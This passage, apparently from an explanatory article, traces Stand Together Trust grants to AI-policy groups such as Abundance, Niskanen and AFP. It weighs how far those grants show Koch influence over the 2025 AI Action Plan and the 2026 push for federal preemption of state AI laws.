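The tax number next to the grant confirms which organisation received it, which matters because "abundance" is also the name of a wider political movement and many policy groups have similar names. In 2024, for example, the Trust gave $745,504 to Americans for Prosperity Foundation but nothing to Americans for Prosperity (AFP), the network's advocacy group, which is a separate organisation. Databases don't always get these relationships right. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a watchdog database of powerful people, describes the Trust as a subsidiary of the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, but the Trust's return does not list the Chamber as a related organisation.

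Chilson is Abundance's head of AI policy. According to *About Neil* (2025), a biography filed with a House committee, he led Stand Together's efforts to encourage innovation, then moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity and from there to Abundance. The Trust funds both groups. His career ties him to the Koch network more closely than a grant alone would, but it also suggests he agreed with the funder long before the 2024 grant.

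### Checking a grantee's own list

The Niskanen Center publishes a list of its funders, with dates and amounts. It includes $150,000 in general support from "Stand Together", starting in August 2023. That name could mean the Trust, the Foundation or the Chamber. The Trust is the most likely, since it gave Niskanen $220,000 in 2024. If the Trust made the 2023 grant, its return for that year should list it under Niskanen's tax number, 45-5308952. ProPublica's summary of that return gives only totals, so the Trust's role remains an inference until someone checks the grant list in the full return.

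The two records also differ for 2024. Niskanen's list includes no Stand Together grant for that year, most likely because the list ends in July and the Trust paid later.

The $150,000 grant is less than 1 percent of the roughly $17 million on Niskanen's list, though some of the other grants cover several years. Even Niskanen doesn't name all its donors, and its list includes four anonymous gifts totaling $1.4 million. Another $1 million came from National Philanthropic Trust, the sponsor of donor-advised funds that has also given heavily to Stand Together Foundation.

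### DeSmog and the AI Action Plan

In December 2025 Geoff Dembicki applied the method to the AI Action Plan that the Trump White House had published in July. He wrote *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* for DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry. He argues that the network is trying to shape AI policy in ways that could benefit Koch's oil and gas business.

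His best evidence is what AFP wrote under its own name. In March 2025 it sent comments to the National Coordination Office, the federal body then developing the plan, asking the administration to "clear the red tape" that kept energy companies from supplying new data centres. Its analysts, Faith Burns and James Czerniawski, counted more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI and called them "couched in fear of the technology". In May AFP wrote to the government's AI and Energy Working Group and offered to help find solutions. When the plan came out, the White House posted a statement from AFP's Brent Gardner praising it.

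There is no need to trace funding to establish this link, because Americans for Prosperity (AFP) is itself part of the Koch network. Its comments prove that the network tried to influence federal AI policy and show what it asked for.

This evidence doesn't prove that the network succeeded in shaping the plan. Dembicki wrote that the network was "attempting to shape" AI policy, but a DeSmog newsletter promoting his article went further and said that AFP "helped influence" the plan. AFP and the plan's drafters both complained about red tape, but so do most people who favour deregulation. Stronger evidence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in AFP's comments and then in the plan, or a drafter's account of using the comments, but Dembicki's article reports neither.

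Dembicki's funding claims concern Dean Ball, a White House adviser who was "intimately involved in the drafting" of the plan. Ball was previously a fellow at the Mercatus Center, which according to DeSmog has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. The article gives no years or exact amounts, but there is little reason to doubt that Koch money has supported Mercatus, which the Trust also funded in 2024. However, the article does not show that this money paid for Ball's work or affected what he wrote in government.

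The second claim is harder to confirm. Ball later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, and Dembicki says its supporters include the Stand Together Trust. The foundation's legal name is Lincoln Network. Neither name appears in the Trust's 2024 grant list, so the Trust gave the foundation no direct grant of more than $5,000 that year.

Dembicki may be right about a different year, but he doesn't give the year or the amount. The money may also have come from another Koch organisation. The Charles Koch Institute made many of the network's policy grants until 2021, and a grantee could easily credit the Trust for one of them. DonorsTrust funded Lincoln Network in 2024, but no public record links that money to Koch.

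Even a confirmed grant to the foundation would add little evidence that Koch money influenced the plan. Ball joined the foundation after he left the White House, so its funding can't explain what he had already written unless he was hoping for the job at the time, and Dembicki offers no evidence that he was.

The article doesn't mention a better-documented link. The Trust gave Abundance $5.7 million in 2024, and in March 2025 *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) gave the institute's advice on the same plan. The document states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's. The funder, amount, year and policy submission are all on record, but the submission's effect on the plan is still unknown.

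AFP and Koch, Inc. did not respond to DeSmog's requests for comment. The article mentions no requests to Stand Together, Mercatus, the Foundation for American Innovation or Ball.

### The business motive

Koch, Inc. has a direct interest in data centres as well as in the fuels that power them. Wiener (2026) reported in *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom*, for the Center for Media and Democracy, that the company's real estate arm launched a data centre business, Edged, in 2024. Edged owns seven US data centres and has proposed or begun six more. Koch began exploring a sale in July 2026, and bids have reached at least $15 billion.

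This gives the company a reason to want faster permits and fewer limits on construction, both of which AFP also wants. Stand Together has found shared goals with technology companies too. It and Amazon both sponsored a Washington conference in December 2025 that covered permitting and energy for AI.

But the network's opposition to technology regulation is older than Edged. *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (Brody, 2020) described Koch groups advising technology companies to resist pressure to police political advertisements or give the government access to encrypted devices. The business interest may explain the current emphasis on energy for AI, but it doesn't explain the network's older preference for light regulation.

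### The 2026 fight over state AI laws

In January 2026 AFP and 42 other organisations asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily, a step known as federal preemption, while it worked on national rules. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules raises costs and hurts start-ups most. The signers deny that they want to leave AI unregulated, saying that existing laws would still apply. Gardner signed first, for AFP, and Chilson signed second, for Abundance. In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, Alliance for the Future, another signer, credits AFP with leading the effort.

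Ten of the 43 signers appear in the Stand Together Trust's 2024 grant list, if "Independent Women" in the letter means the Independent Women's Forum. They received $7.6 million in total, about three quarters of which went to Abundance. Four of the ten received $34,000 or less under the code "KAP", which probably stands for a training programme for nonprofit staff. Saying only that ten signers took Koch money would therefore make the funding sound more evenly spread, and more closely tied to policy work, than it was.

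Most of the signers, including NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, are not on the Trust's list. These three are trade groups with their own reasons to want a single national rule. The letter is good evidence that AFP organised a coalition, but it does little to show that Koch grants created it.

AFP, the Foundation for American Innovation and R Street have also worked together on energy. The Washington Times (2026) listed them among the signatories of a second letter, which urged the Senate to remove federal barriers to off-grid power that data centres could use. The signatures show that the groups share a position, but they don't supply the evidence missing from DeSmog's claim about the foundation's funding.

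Other 2026 reporting relies on less direct links. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) investigated Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that says it has $50 million. Its known backers are technology investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Koch link is through the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, who also sits on the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which another watchdog has traced to the Koch network. Leamer's two roles don't show that Koch money reached Build American AI, and the Trust's 2024 list has no grant to the Alliance either.

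The date of the funding can also weaken a link. DeSmog's *Climate Denier Group Pushes States to Embrace Coal Power for Data Centers* (2026) covers the Heartland Institute and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Lisa Graves of the research group True North Research told DeSmog that Koch family foundations had funded both in the past. The Trust's 2024 list shows $297,400 for ALEC and nothing for Heartland, so the link to ALEC is more current than Graves's statement suggests, and the link to Heartland may be only in the past. ALEC did not respond to DeSmog's questions.

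Some watchdogs define Koch funding so broadly that a reader can't tell what the link is. Consumer Watchdog's *Koch Network* (2026), part of a guide to 22 groups, lists 15 of them as Koch-funded, but it counts DonorsTrust as a Koch-linked funder. Only seven of the 15 are on the 2024 grant list of the Trust, which is a Koch organisation. The other eight may have received Koch grants in other years, grants from other Koch organisations, or money from DonorsTrust, which has many donors.

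### From funding to influence

People on both sides of the AI debate use staffing and financial ties to question their opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) cited such ties to question two groups that support state AI laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied in the Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* that the group had worked with people from both parties in Utah. In 2023, Politico applied the same method to Open Philanthropy, which was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Anyone convinced by this kind of evidence against Koch should be equally convinced by it in these cases.

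The main objection to the inference is that funders choose groups that already agree with them. Londono (2026) argued for light-touch AI rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published on the Cato Institute's blog after the 2026 midterms. Cato has argued for limited government for decades, so the Trust's 2024 grant can't have created its outlook. But Charles Koch helped found Cato in the 1970s, so it isn't a clear example of independence.

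The Trust's grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which often wants stronger rules than the free-market groups do, is also evidence that the Trust doesn't simply pay groups to take positions. Of the eight technology-focused groups that the Trust funded in 2024, only Abundance signed the preemption letter. Some of the others may agree with the letter but avoid signing joint letters. Still, if the Trust were paying for signatures, more of the eight would probably have signed.

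Many grantees also have other funders with an interest in AI. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that OpenAI had given grants to the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation, both of which received money from the Trust in 2024. If either group now takes a position that suits both funders, the grants alone can't show which funder influenced it, if either did.

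Grantees tend to object most strongly to the suggestion that donors created their movement. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a critical article in The New Republic, quotes Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, who said at a 2025 conference of the wider abundance movement that "abundance is not this astroturfed conspiracy". The institute received $250,000 from the Trust in 2024. Trembath may well be right about where the ideas came from, but donors can still affect which ideas spread.

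The best argument that the grants matter is that a funder can decide who has the time and staff to answer a federal request for comments, testify to Congress or organise a letter, even if it changes no one's mind. Chilson probably favoured light regulation before Abundance hired him, but $5.7 million can pay for many more people to develop and promote that view, and a scholar who disagrees may have no comparable funder. The effect should be largest where a group depends heavily on one source. Niskanen could lose its Stand Together grant without much trouble, while Abundance would probably have to make cuts or find another large donor.

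But the network is only one of many sources of money in the debate. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. That is about 26 times what the Trust gave the eight technology-focused groups in 2024. The comparison is rough because the industry money went mainly to elections, while the Trust's grants pay for research and advocacy that can continue for years.
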